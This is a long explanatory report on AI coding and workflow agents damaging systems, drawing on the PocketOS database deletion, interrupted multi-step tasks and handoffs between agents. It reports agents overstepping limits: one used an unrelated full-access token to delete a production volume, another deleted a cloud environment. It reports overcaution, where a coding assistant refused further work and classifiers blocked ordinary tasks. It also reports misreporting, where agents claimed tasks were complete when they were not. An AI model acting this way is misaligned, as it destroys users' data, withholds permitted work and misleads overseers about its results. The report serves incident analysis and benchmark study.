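The planning mode only partly replaces a code freeze. Replit's *Plan mode* describes a setting that lets users ask questions and prepare work without changing code or data. Once the user turns it off, the agent can build again. When Masad announced the mode, SaaStr objected that it would not truly enforce a freeze. Another Replit help page describes planning without a separate mode, in which the user asks for a plan in ordinary language and should say so explicitly if the agent is not to carry it out. This user relies on an instruction in the chat, as Lemkin did, but the agent can no longer write to the production database,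 even if it ignores the instruction.

### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its database ran on Railway, a company that hosts apps and their data. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an agent in Cursor deleted the database on April 24, 2026. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

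PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, the test copy of the service, when it found that some login credentials did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk-like storage that Railway attaches to a service.

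To do that, the agent needed permission from Railway. It searched the files it could read and found a token, which works as a password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services. The agent used it in a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds.

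The request contained the command `volumeDelete` and a volume ID beginning with `3d2c42fb`. Nothing in the ID indicated whether the volume belonged to staging or production. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume.

The agent wrote this message after the deletion, in reply to Crane's question, though Crane treats it as a confession. The rule it quotes does not quite fit, because it forbids destructive git commands that the user has not requested, and deleting a volume is not a git command. Crane's main conclusion does not depend on the message. Both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules were supposed to prevent destructive actions, and the deletion happened anyway. He argues that such rules are only advice to a model, and that the API itself has to enforce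 any limit.

PocketOS had separate environments, which Replit lacked in July 2025. The separation did not protect PocketOS because the agent working in staging could read a token that was also valid for production.

### Crane and Railway on the token

Both sides agree that the token was far too powerful, but they disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower one. Crane writes that every Railway token gives full control and can't be limited to an environment or a type of operation, and that Railway's users have asked for such limits for years. He says he would never have stored the token if he had known it could delete a production volume.

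Railway replied in a blog post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The post lists tokens that cover a whole account, a single workspace, or a single project, down to one environment within it. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required.

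A token limited to the staging environment should have prevented the deletion of a production volume. But the narrower tokens on Abdelwahab's list differ in where they work, and he does not describe one that can only manage web addresses. He describes only one type as having granular permissions, and it is for third-party apps that a user allows to act on their behalf. Crane was therefore wrong that every token was unlimited, but Railway's answer does not fully address his complaint about which operations a token allows.

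Abdelwahab also explains that the deletion was immediate because the agent used an older API route with no delay. When a person deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before removing it so that they could change their mind.

### What PocketOS got back

Crane first believed the backups were gone too. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and Crane could no longer access his. According to Railway's *Backups*, users can schedule daily copies that Railway keeps for six days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days.

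PocketOS restored the newest backup Crane could use, which was three months old. On Saturday people arrived to pick up cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe payment records. The old backup also left PocketOS's own records inconsistent with Stripe's. Customers who had joined in the past three months were missing from the database, but Stripe was still billing them.

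When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours had passed, and Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered it shortly afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a post dated April 27 in which Crane writes that Railway's chief executive has just told him of the recovery. Good Morning America (2026) dates Crane's announcement to Sunday, April 26. A difference in time zones would explain the two dates.

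Crane's post puts the deletion on Friday afternoon, although Good Morning America calls Sunday the day after the incident. PocketOS was therefore without its recent data for about two days. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed to ABC News that his team had restored the backups 30 minutes after he contacted Crane, but those 30 minutes were only the last part of the two days.

Crane told ABC News that Cooper stepped in the moment he found out. This is hard to reconcile with Crane's first post, where he wrote that he had alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion and that Cooper had replied that it should not have been possible. If the restore took only half an hour, most of the two days passed before someone with the necessary access started it.

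Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete. Crane confirmed that Railway had recovered the data but gave no figures in that post.

Railway recovered the data from a copy that it could still reach and Crane could not, but neither company has made clear which backup that was. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in the dashboard, which suggests that they still existed. He adds that Railway keeps "disaster backups" of every customer's data at another site, in case of a fire or a hardware failure. Cooper mentioned both kinds of backup in his statement to ABC News.

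### Railway's new delay and its limits

Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out any deletion requested through the API, as it already did for deletions in the dashboard, and it also delays deleting the backups. A reply to sungkhum in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirms the two-day period. With that delay, Crane could have undone the deletion himself on Friday afternoon.

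The delay applies to deleting a volume but not to commands run inside a database. Some time after the PocketOS case, docrocket-mad (2026) asked for help on Railway's forum in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, having lost an active business's booking, customer and financial records. `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE` deletes a group of tables and everything that depends on them. The post does not mention an agent, but an agent with the database password could run the same command.

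The user asked for the kind of recovery that PocketOS had received, believing that Railway's blog credited that recovery to the disaster backups, though the blog does not identify the source. According to the accepted answer on the forum, Railway would not help because the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command, which Railway could not reverse without scheduled or manual backups. The user was left trying to reconstruct the data from PostgreSQL's write-ahead log, which records each change before the database applies it, and complained that the blog implied more protection than Railway offers.

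Railway also wants agents to use tools it has built for them. Its MCP server, which connects agents to Railway, offers a fixed set of operations and uses short-lived tokens that are not stored in a file. Abdelwahab writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that could be true only if the agent has no other way to reach Railway. PocketOS's agent could run shell commands, so it could have bypassed such a server and sent its request with the token from the file.

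### Later cases and disputed ones

DataTalks.Club, a site that offers free courses on working with data, lost its production database in early 2026. According to an account published by its founder, Alexey Grigorev, he was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes rented servers and databases according to written instructions. Terraform relies on a state file that lists everything it manages. Grigorev had moved to a new computer without that file, so Terraform treated the existing site as missing and began to create duplicates.

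Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates. He also gave it the old state file, which listed the real site. The agent used that file and ran `terraform destroy`, which removes everything on the list. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic snapshots he had counted on. Amazon, which hosted the site, found a snapshot that he could not see in his own account and restored the data about a day later.

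In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live PostgreSQL database hosted by Supabase for a test database. The owner recovered only part of the data. Keeping test and live databases separate does not prevent this mistake if the agent has the passwords to both. If it has only the test database's password, any command it sends to the live database fails with an error.

A case at Amazon involved an outage rather than a lost customer database. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, had let its coding agent Kiro make changes to a system in December 2025. The agent chose to delete and recreate the environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, not AI, saying an engineer had overly broad permissions. It added that the interruption affected one service, which shows customers their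 costs, in one region of mainland China.

The two accounts are largely compatible. The permissions explain how the agent could delete the environment, but not why it chose to. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, and the same is true of the token at PocketOS.

The Challenge Sverige lost an edit in October 2026, but this is weaker evidence about agents because their role in the loss is disputed.

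### Permissions, separation and backups

The agents in these cases had more access than their tasks required. Lemkin's agent could delete live records while building an app, and PocketOS's agent could find a token for an entire hosting account while repairing a test environment. An agent can use any password or token in the files it can read, whether or not anyone meant it to.

Some companies try to remove the dangerous command instead. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) presents a new version of the database tool Prisma that has no command for resetting a database. This removes one way for an agent using Prisma to wipe a database, but it would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent went through the hosting company to delete the storage underneath the database.

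Separate environments help more, provided that the passwords are separate too. Separate databases would very probably have saved Lemkin's data, because his agent used the only connection it had. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the token also worked in production. The owner of a small shop could check whether an agent can get into the live database by logging in to the machine where the agent works and trying to open the database with any passwords stored there.

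The deletions at both PocketOS and DataTalks.Club also removed recent backups from the owners' view. The owners got their data back because the hosting company still had a copy, but neither had planned for that copy or could restore it without help. A business can keep its own backup out of an agent's reach by storing it in an account whose password is not on the agent's machine.

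## Tasks that stop midway and leave partial changes

The agents at Replit and PocketOS made deletions that nobody wanted. An agent can also damage a system by stopping before it finishes a task, even if every step it took was correct.

### Why a run ends early

Often the agent ends the task itself before it has carried out every required step, although nothing has visibly failed. *SHIELDA* (2025), a scheme for classifying and handling agent failures, calls this "stopping too early". For example, the agent tests the one page it has just edited, sees that the page loads, and concludes that the whole change works. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) says that work which changes the workspace also requires confirmation that the change took effect. It gives the example of AndroidWorld, a test for agents that operate phones, which counts a text message as sent only if the phone's message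 database contains it.

Other runs stop when they reach a limit. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) describes runs that end because the agent repeats its actions, exceeds its step limit or produces three invalid commands in a row. Claude Code blocks requests when a user has used up their plan's allowance, until the allowance resets. It can wait and then continue the task, but a weekly limit may leave a change half-finished for days.

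Crashes and lost connections also end runs. According to Anthropic, Claude Code retries a failed request up to ten times, but not if the model had already completed a tool call when the response broke off, because a retry could run the same call twice. If a response contains three file edits and the connection drops during the third, Claude Code makes the first two, discards the third, and continues from the results. If a sub-agent fails permanently after making tool calls but before writing any text, the main agent receives only an error message and has to inspect the files to find out what the sub-agent changed.

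Users also interrupt runs, sometimes for good reason. Matt Shumer saved some of his files by stopping the deletion of his home folder partway. The remaining causes are a model provider's safety filter blocking a response and the model declining to continue.

In bug reports on Cursor's forum, interrupted runs left files in different states. In *Cursor+Claude 3.7 is dropping long responses prematurely?*, the run stopped while applying new code to a file and left the file unchanged. In *Agent interrupted mid-task*, the agent added a heading to a document and stopped before writing the text below it. It resumed when told to continue. A user in a third thread, *Cursor keeps interrupting its responses and can't execute completely at one time*, complained that no message marked the interruption. Without one, a user may mistake a partial edit for a finished one.

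### A renamed column and 14 files

Suppose a library keeps its loans in a database table, and the librarian asks an agent to rename the table's `due` column to `due_date`. Fourteen source files use this column. The agent renames the column with one command, edits nine of the files, and then reaches its step limit.

- The nine edited files work. They include the lending desk and the members' page, so staff can lend books and members can see when to return them.
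- The other five files fail because they still ask for `due`, which no longer exists. Staff cannot renew a loan or calculate a fine, and the program that emails reminders every night stops with an error.
- The dates themselves are safe, because renaming a column does not change its contents.

Staff will notice the broken renewals within minutes but may not notice the missing reminders for weeks, especially if the program treats a failed query as an empty result and reports that no books are overdue. Even the nine edited files may not take effect immediately. If the library's web server loads its code only at startup, it keeps running the old version of all 14 files until someone restarts it.

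To repair the system, someone has to edit the last five files or undo everything. Restoring only the nine edited files with git would make all 14 fail.

The agent could have avoided this by keeping both names valid until the end:

1. It adds an empty column `due_date`.
2. It installs a trigger, a rule that the database applies whenever a row changes. This one copies a date written to either column into the other.
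3. It copies the existing dates into `due_date`.
4. It edits the 14 files one by one.
5. It checks that nothing uses `due` any more, then removes the trigger and the old column in a single transaction.

Programmers often leave out the trigger when they shorten this to "add the new column, move the code, remove the old column". Without the trigger, a system with only some of its code moved would run without errors but use wrong dates. If an edited file recorded a renewal in `due_date`, the reminder program would still read the old date in `due` and send a reminder to a member who had already renewed.

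| The agent stops after | If it renames the column first | If it adds a column first |
|---|---|---|
| the first database change | all 14 files fail | all 14 work |
| nine file edits | nine work, five fail | all 14 work |
| all 14 file edits | all 14 work | all 14 work, and the old column is left over |

While both columns exist, even a half-edited file works because every column name in it is valid. If the task stops early, the worst it can leave behind is an extra column and its trigger.

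### Long tasks

A task with more steps gives the agent more opportunities to stop midway. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the agent completes all *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. With a 98% success rate per step, it completes a 50-step task about 36% of the time. To complete the task 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.8% per step.

If every step changes something, most of the incomplete runs would leave a partial state. About 62% of all runs would stop after at least one step had succeeded, and only 2% would fail at the first step.

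The same arithmetic shows the benefit of the safer order in the library. Renaming the column first takes 15 steps, one for the column and 14 for the files. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, the agent finishes 74% of the time, stops harmlessly before the rename 2% of the time, and leaves broken pages the remaining 24% of the time. The safer order takes 18 steps, so the agent finishes only 70% of the time, but stopping early never breaks a page.

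These figures are illustrative because the steps of a real task are not independent. An agent can often correct a failed command and carry on, which makes long tasks easier than the formula suggests, but a mistaken assumption early on can spoil many later steps.

### Half-finished replacements

*ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle a state that is already partial, out of date or contradictory. Its 362 generated tasks covered 17 scenarios in a simulated office system with a task board, calendar, email and files. Seven models worked on the tasks, entering one command at a time for up to 25 steps. A program then checked the final state. A task counted towards strict accuracy only if every required check passed, and a separate score gave partial credit.

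In the hardest scenario, the agent had to replace a wrong record. In one task, the board contained an outdated next step for a product release in Seattle, and the agent had to retire it, create the correct one and add a matching meeting to the calendar. Several models never succeeded, and Lai and colleagues report strict accuracy below 17% for every model, though elsewhere in the paper they report 17.4% for the best one.

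Many agents did only half of the replacement, which Lai and colleagues call "hallucinated completion". Some retired the old task and stopped before creating the new one, leaving the team with no next step. Others created the new task but left the old one on the board, so the team had two next steps that contradicted each other.

The scores for state repair, the wider category that includes these replacements, also suggest that the agents usually got partway. GPT-5.3-Codex passed only 13% of the repair tasks but earned about 68% of the available credit. The step limit probably did not hold it back. On tasks whose reference solution has nine commands, it ran an average of 8.1, a third of its allowance, and passed about 35%. Some tasks may have a shorter solution than the reference, but the low pass rate suggests that the agent usually stopped too soon.

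One scenario tested whether agents could resume interrupted work. Half of a release setup was already in place, and the agent had to add a missing file and email a summary. Strict accuracy ranged from 17% to 90% across models. Agents that checked the existing records first tended to succeed, while those that started from scratch created duplicates.

The Seattle task includes an explicit instruction to replace the outdated next step, so a vague request does not explain why agents did only half of that. The instruction about the meeting is less explicit, because the agent is told to leave it "correctly set" but not that it is missing. The results date from May 2026, before Claude Opus 5 and other newer models came out.

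### Agents that finish with work still open

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) recorded how each run ended. Its agents contacted insurers, clinics and suppliers to help simulated patients get care, and did not write code. The 47 cases were based on real ones. In one, the agent must find out which insurance plan pays for a patient's new walker, obtain a prescription and order the walker.

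Each of 14 models attempted every case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs, with a limit of 150 actions per run. In 1,053 runs, the agent missed at least one required outcome. The agent ended 744 of these runs (71%) itself by calling a tool named `finish`, while only 219 reached the action limit.

In 97% of the runs that finished early, the agent had already performed at least one operation, meaning an action that changes the state of the case, such as submitting an order. This could leave a patient with a prescription but no order for a walker.

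The final reports were often wrong too. Of 717 reports that clearly claimed the case was complete, 233 came from runs that had not reached all the required outcomes. Claude Opus 5 was right in 88% of these claims and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 30%. These figures are less certain than the others because people had to judge what each report claimed, and the first two reviewers agreed only moderately.

Raising the 150-action limit would do little to help agents that stop by themselves. Gemini 3.7 Flash took an average of 46 steps, and all 87 of its incomplete runs ended before the limit. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, reached the limit in 54% of its runs, so a higher one might help it.

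Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that the agents failed mainly because they didn't work out the steps needed to reach the outcome. When two of the models were given a verified list of steps, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. This result doesn't fit a model in which agents fail mostly through random, equally likely slips. It also suggests a remedy for the library, where the librarian could give the agent a list of the 14 files at the start.

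### Leftover files and changed environments

An agent can complete a user's task without cleaning up afterward. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured this on about 7,400 programming tasks from 115 real projects. It tested three open-source agent programs, each with three models, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some tasks asked the agent only to run or test one function. Claude Code left unrequested files behind in 79% of these runs, although it failed the task in only 0.5%. The count excludes temporary files that the agent removed before it finished. Some of the remaining files may have been reasonable to create, since the agent was allowed to write a separate test program if it needed one, but it didn't delete them afterwards.

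Agents also made changes to the project's environment that went beyond what the task required, such as installing packages or running `git checkout`. The highest rate was 53%, for the agent program OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude Code's was 28%. An extra package can hide a fault because the project then works on that machine but fails on others that lack the package. A language model classified these changes from the logs, and its classifications matched those of human reviewers 92.5% of the time in a sample of 200 runs.

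A low rate of leftover files does not always mean that an agent is careful. With GPT-5, the agent program Agno left unrequested files in only 2.5% of these runs, but it failed the task in 98%.

In other tasks, which resemble the library's more closely, the agent had to move a function to another file and update every file that used it. Do and colleagues found that agents missed some of those files because they had not checked where the project used the function.

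Do and colleagues found that written rules did not reliably reduce misbehavior. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, telling agents to inspect the relevant files and stay within the task lowered the average rate of misbehavior slightly in OpenHands, from 18.2% to 17.0%, and raised it slightly in another program, smolagents. Combining selected rules with special-purpose tools, such as one that changes only a single function, lowered the average to 12.3% in OpenHands and 6.1% in smolagents. The OpenHands agent could still bypass the new tools through its ordinary editor or the shell. The study used models from 2025, so newer ones may have different rates.

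### Refusals partway through

The best-known refusal in the middle of a programming job happened in March 2025. A developer with the username janswist was making a racing game in Cursor when the assistant refused to write more code after 750 to 800 lines. *Coding AI refuses to write code, tells user to learn programming* quotes the assistant's message, which starts "I cannot generate code for you, as that would be completing your work". The assistant advised the developer to work out the code for fading skid marks himself.

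The bug report *Cursor told me I should learn coding* describes an AI that refused to continue, leaving a developer with an unfinished game. Nobody in the thread mentions a lost or broken file. TechSpot describes the refusal as abrupt and says the AI scolded the programmer, but the original report makes the incident seem less serious. The developer was using Cursor's inline editor, had not known that Cursor had an agent mode, and wrote that he had been "basically nagging it to continue". Another user had three files of more than 1,500 lines and had never seen such a message.

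AI Productivity's *Claude Keeps Cutting Off Conversations Mid-Task, Users Report* describes later complaints that Claude ended conversations before it had finished formatting a document or applying a series of corrections. The account is secondhand and describes no damage beyond the unfinished work. A partly corrected document is still readable, but its owner may not know which corrections were made.

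A provider's safeguard can stop a run even when the model would have continued. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that several Claude models have classifiers, separate filters that can decline a request. The program that sent the request receives a normal response marked as a refusal, not an error. If the program checks only for errors, it could treat the refusal as the end of the task.

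The refusal may come partway through the model's response, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial response. Discarding it does not undo the agent's earlier actions in the session. If the library's agent had edited nine files before a filter blocked its tenth request, those edits would remain.

Users report such blocks during ordinary work. In *Claude opus 4.7*, a Cursor user describes being blocked on changes as small as switching a setting from true to false. yurukusa's *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* lists complaints about blocks during system administration and firmware flashing (overwriting a device's built-in software). Interrupted flashing is a worry because a device with incomplete firmware may not start. But a flashing program normally runs separately from the model, so a block would be more likely to prevent the next step than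 to interrupt the overwriting.

yurukusa also describes sessions in which the filter blocked every later message too. That is plausible, because every request includes the earlier conversation, along with whatever triggered the filter. The agent then cannot finish the work, undo it or explain what it has done. Claude's apps can avoid some of these dead ends by switching to another model when a filter flags a message to Opus 5 or Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic, this is the default, and the conversation pauses if the user has turned it off.

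There are no known, well-documented cases of damage caused by an agent refusing to continue partway through a task. This is weak evidence that such refusals are harmless, because people who complain about them usually describe the refusal message and seldom mention the state of their files.

### Stopping before and after the first change

If the library's agent declines before it renames the column, the librarian loses some time but the system works as before, whereas if it declines after editing nine files, the library can't renew loans. An agent should therefore raise any doubts about a task before its first change, which means checking early whether it has the permissions and information for the last step.

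*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) makes refusal an explicit option for the agent. At any step, the agent can check whether its plan is safe and then call a tool, answer, or refuse with a stated reason. Refusing ends the run, which prevents further unsafe actions but does not undo any the agent has already taken.

The prompts in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) instead tell the agent to finish every step that is still safe, refuse the one that conflicts with a policy, and report that it cannot complete the task. This works well in the library example if the agent has used the safer order, because it could move all 14 files, refuse to delete the old column, and leave a working system. The rule works badly when a safe step depends on the refused one. Suppose the librarian asks the agent to give every member a new card number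 and email it to them. If the agent changes the numbers but refuses to send the emails, the members' cards stop working and nobody has told them why.

An agent may also reverse its refusal. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often agents that had refused an unsafe request went on to carry it out as the interaction continued. Claude Opus 4.6 did so after 8% of its refusals and Mistral Large 3 after 60%. A user who finds a task half-finished has a reason to keep pressing the agent, which may then carry out the step it refused.

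An agent that stops after making changes should finish them, revert them or describe them to the user. In the library, finishing means editing the last five files. The agent can still do this before it stops if it objects to something else, such as the reminder emails. Reverting means restoring the column's old name and undoing the agent's own edits in the nine files, while keeping any edits the librarian has made there.

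If the agent can do neither, its description has to be specific enough for someone else to continue. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on industrial data analysis, is a useful model. When the data show that the next analysis would be invalid, the agent has to report which condition failed, the value that caused the failure, and what the plant must do before work can resume. The library's agent would have to report that the column is now called `due_date`, name the nine files it has changed and the five it has not, and warn that renewals, fines and reminders will fail until someone edits those five. William Baude recovered his lecture notes after the agent reported deleting them. If the library's agent said only "I can't continue with this task", the librarian would have to learn about the broken reminders from the members.

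## Continuing from the state a failed agent left

When an agent leaves a task unfinished or wrong, another agent often has to continue it. The user may open a new session or switch to a stronger model. The new agent has to work out which of the existing changes are right. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents continuing earlier work usually did worse than agents starting from the original files, unless a stronger model had done the earlier work.

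### How SWE-Residual recreates failed work

*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks from two existing benchmarks. In DeepSWE, an agent must make substantial changes to a software project, and in Terminal-Bench, it must complete a job on a whole machine through the command line. Both benchmarks check the result with tests the agent never sees.

Three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-3.8-27B and GLM-5.3, first attempted the tasks from the original state, with up to eight hours per attempt. Li and colleagues kept an attempt only if the agent had made a substantive change and declared the task complete, but the hidden tests still failed. Two people then independently reviewed each remaining attempt. They rejected attempts that did not seriously address the request, as well as tasks whose tests did not match the request, because such tests can make good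 work look like a failure.

Li and colleagues then rebuilt the states so that other agents could start from them. For DeepSWE, they applied the first agent's changes to a fresh copy of the project as uncommitted edits, which a new agent can see with `git status` and discard. For Terminal-Bench, they replayed the first agent's commands on a fresh machine and saved the result, including running processes. They ran the hidden tests again to confirm that each rebuilt state still failed. This left 198 states from 111 tasks, 165 from DeepSWE and 33 from Terminal-Bench.

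The DeepSWE states look finished. The median state passes 98.4% of the hidden tests, and more than half fail only one to three tests.

The new agent receives only the original request, so it isn't told about the earlier attempt. It also attempts the task from the original state, with the same instructions, budget and tests. Without that second run, a low score might only mean that the tasks are hard, which is likely because at least one agent had already failed each of them.

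### How much success fell

All five models that Li and colleagues tested solved fewer tasks when they started from the leftovers:

| Model | DeepSWE, original state | DeepSWE, leftovers | Terminal-Bench, original state | Terminal-Bench, leftovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 38.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
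| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 33.3% | 12.7% |

Success rates fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on DeepSWE and by 20.6 to 34.9 points on Terminal-Bench. They fell regardless of which of the three earlier models had left the state behind.

The starting state also changed how the models ranked. On DeepSWE, GLM-5.3-Flash scored almost 18 points higher than Qwen-3.8-Flash when both started from the original state, but 15 points lower when both started from the state a failed agent left. A score on an ordinary benchmark is therefore a poor guide to which model should take over another agent's work.

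The Terminal-Bench figures are less certain because they cover only 21 tasks, so a single task changes a model's score by almost five points when it starts from the original state. None of the five models is from Anthropic, so the results may not apply to Claude Code.

### Acceptance bias

Li and colleagues attribute many of the failures to what they call acceptance bias. The new agent decides what is left to do based on the existing work, without comparing that work with the request.

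One DeepSWE task, one-dump, required an encryption package. The state the first agent left failed 11 hidden tests, all of which Gemini-3.8-Flash had passed when it started from the original state. When Gemini started from the first agent's state instead, it reviewed the existing changes, ran the package's own tests, which all passed, and submitted after 43 steps without changing any files. It wrote in its final message, "I have implemented the requested encryption package." The reference solution changes `encryption/encryption.go`, which neither the first agent nor Gemini had touched.

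This was common on DeepSWE, where exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start in 58.9% to 88.2% of failed runs, depending on the model. The agents were capable of passing most of these tests. They passed 72.8% to 88.4% of the tests that the leftovers failed when they started from the original state, but only 14.4% to 47.7% when they started from the leftovers. The agents inspected the earlier work in every run and could have discarded all of it and started again, but they never did.

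Li and colleagues also report that in failed runs, the agents kept 86.4% to 98.6% of the first agent's lines. This is weaker evidence, because most of the lines in a project that passes 98% of its tests are probably worth keeping.

Li and colleagues looked at files that the reference solution changes but the first agent had not. Agents changed at least one of these files in 40.5% to 47.9% of runs that started from the original state, but in only 6.7% to 15.0% of runs that started from the state the first agent left. They often opened these files without changing them. Part of the difference may be harmless, since the first agent could have put the same function somewhere else.

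In 11 of 30 failed runs that Li and colleagues sampled, GPT-6-Sol identified the fault in the earlier work and tried to repair it. Gemini, Qwen and GLM each did so in at most two of 30. GPT-6-Sol's score on DeepSWE still fell by 32 points, so identifying a fault did not guarantee a successful repair.

Gemini, Qwen and GLM also had success rates 14 to 23 percentage points lower in runs where they kept more of the earlier work than usual. Keeping the work may not have caused the failures, since an agent that has not found the fault has little reason to change anything.

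Li and colleagues did not test a remedy, such as warning the agent that the existing work might be wrong. They also studied only work that an agent had declared complete, most of it close to passing on DeepSWE. Interrupted changes like the library's and destroyed databases like PocketOS's differ because the next agent can often see at once that something is broken. *ContinuityBench* studies interruptions by stopping agents at chosen points and resuming from the partial state.

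*Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, a 2026 benchmark, applies a similar idea to computer-use agents. Each agent resumes from one of its own failed states without being warned of an error. The benchmark scores whether the agent recognizes a problem separately from whether it completes the task, which is useful given GPT-6-Sol's failed repairs.

### Passing on the history of the earlier attempt

The new agents in SWE-Residual received the first agent's files but not the record of its session. Passing on that record might help them avoid the same mistakes, but the evidence is mixed.

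Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test in which five models took over Terminal-Bench tasks that a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, had failed. They solved 11.2% of the tasks on average, compared with 26.3% on the ordinary Terminal-Bench. They did worst when they received the full list of GPT-4o mini's actions, better with a summary, and best with only the machine as GPT-4o mini had left it.

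Letta, which builds long-running agents, does not say whether the two averages cover the same tasks. If the higher one covers all of Terminal-Bench, part of the drop came from the recovery tasks being harder. Harder tasks would not explain why more history made the results worse. But the models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle a long history better.

KC and Budathoki (2026) found in *Handoff Debt* that a record of the earlier run helped an agent take over after an interruption. They stopped a Qwen agent on 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The stopping points included its first edit and its first edit after a failed test, leaving 181 partly changed projects. Three models then continued from each project, with the files alone or with one of three records: the full log, a written summary, or notes with fixed headings.

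A second Qwen agent typically needed 99 events, counting both its actions and their results, when it had only the files, and 41 when it had the full log. KC and Budathoki call the effort of rediscovering earlier work "handoff debt". Across the three models, the log reduced the number of events by 57% to 59%, and the two kinds of notes reduced it by 20% to 46%.

The records improved success less consistently. In 61 of the 181 projects, the first agent had solved the task before the interruption. Of the 110 projects that still needed work, the three models finished 13.6% to 23.6% with the files alone, and 23.6% to 28.2% with the record that worked best for each model. Notes sometimes left out an exact test command that the next agent needed. In other runs, the next agent relied too heavily on the first agent's explanation and continued in the wrong direction.

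The relative strength of the two models may explain why Recovery-Bench and Handoff Debt disagree. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested handoffs from a weak model to a strong one, and the reverse, on SWE-bench Verified. It used two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and two GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Sol. Removing the weak model's history while keeping its edits raised the strong Claude model's success rate from 69.2% to 72.4%, and the strong GPT model's from 67.5% to 79.7%. Removing the strong model's history lowered the weak Claude model's success rate from 65.6% to 60.9%, and the weak GPT model's from 81.0% to 75.4%.

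This fits the other two results. GPT-4o mini was weaker than the models that took over from it in Recovery-Bench, while the models in Handoff Debt were similar in size. The instructions may also matter. KC and Budathoki told the new agent that the record came from a previous agent and that it should check important claims. When Ganz and colleagues passed on the full history, they did not tell the new model that another model had written it.

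### Changing work that was already correct

An agent that takes over a task can also make the opposite mistake and change code that needs no change. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested this with a benchmark called FixedBench. They gave agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The agents still changed the program in 35% to 65% of cases, not counting edits to tests and documentation.

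Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone more often when it looked at the git history or tried to reproduce the bug before editing. But in about a quarter of the runs where it made a needless change, it had already recognized that the bug was gone.

Gloaguen and colleagues found that the wording of the request made a large difference. When they told the agents to reproduce the bug first and make no changes if it was absent, Sonnet correctly left the code alone in 80.5% of cases, up from 65.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 88.5%, up from 60.5%. Telling the agents only to reproduce the bug first did not help.

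The same instruction made results worse when the existing fix was wrong. In 150 further cases, Gloaguen and colleagues gave Sonnet code that already contained a failed fix by GPT-5 nano. With the plain bug report, Sonnet changed the code in only 29.3% of these cases and solved 8.7%, whereas it solved 27.3% of the same tasks when it started from the original code. With the added instruction, it changed the code in 18.7% of cases and solved 6.0%. Telling the agent that it could leave the code unchanged therefore reduced needless edits but also made it more likely to accept a bad fix.

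### Repairing the leftovers or starting again

When a strong model takes over from a weak one, it can continue from the state the weak model left or start again. Ganz and colleagues compared the two approaches. The costs below are averages per task and include the weak model's work up to the switch.

| What the strong model does | Claude: solved | Claude: cost | GPT: solved | GPT: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
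| Continues with the edits and the full history | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Continues with the edits only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
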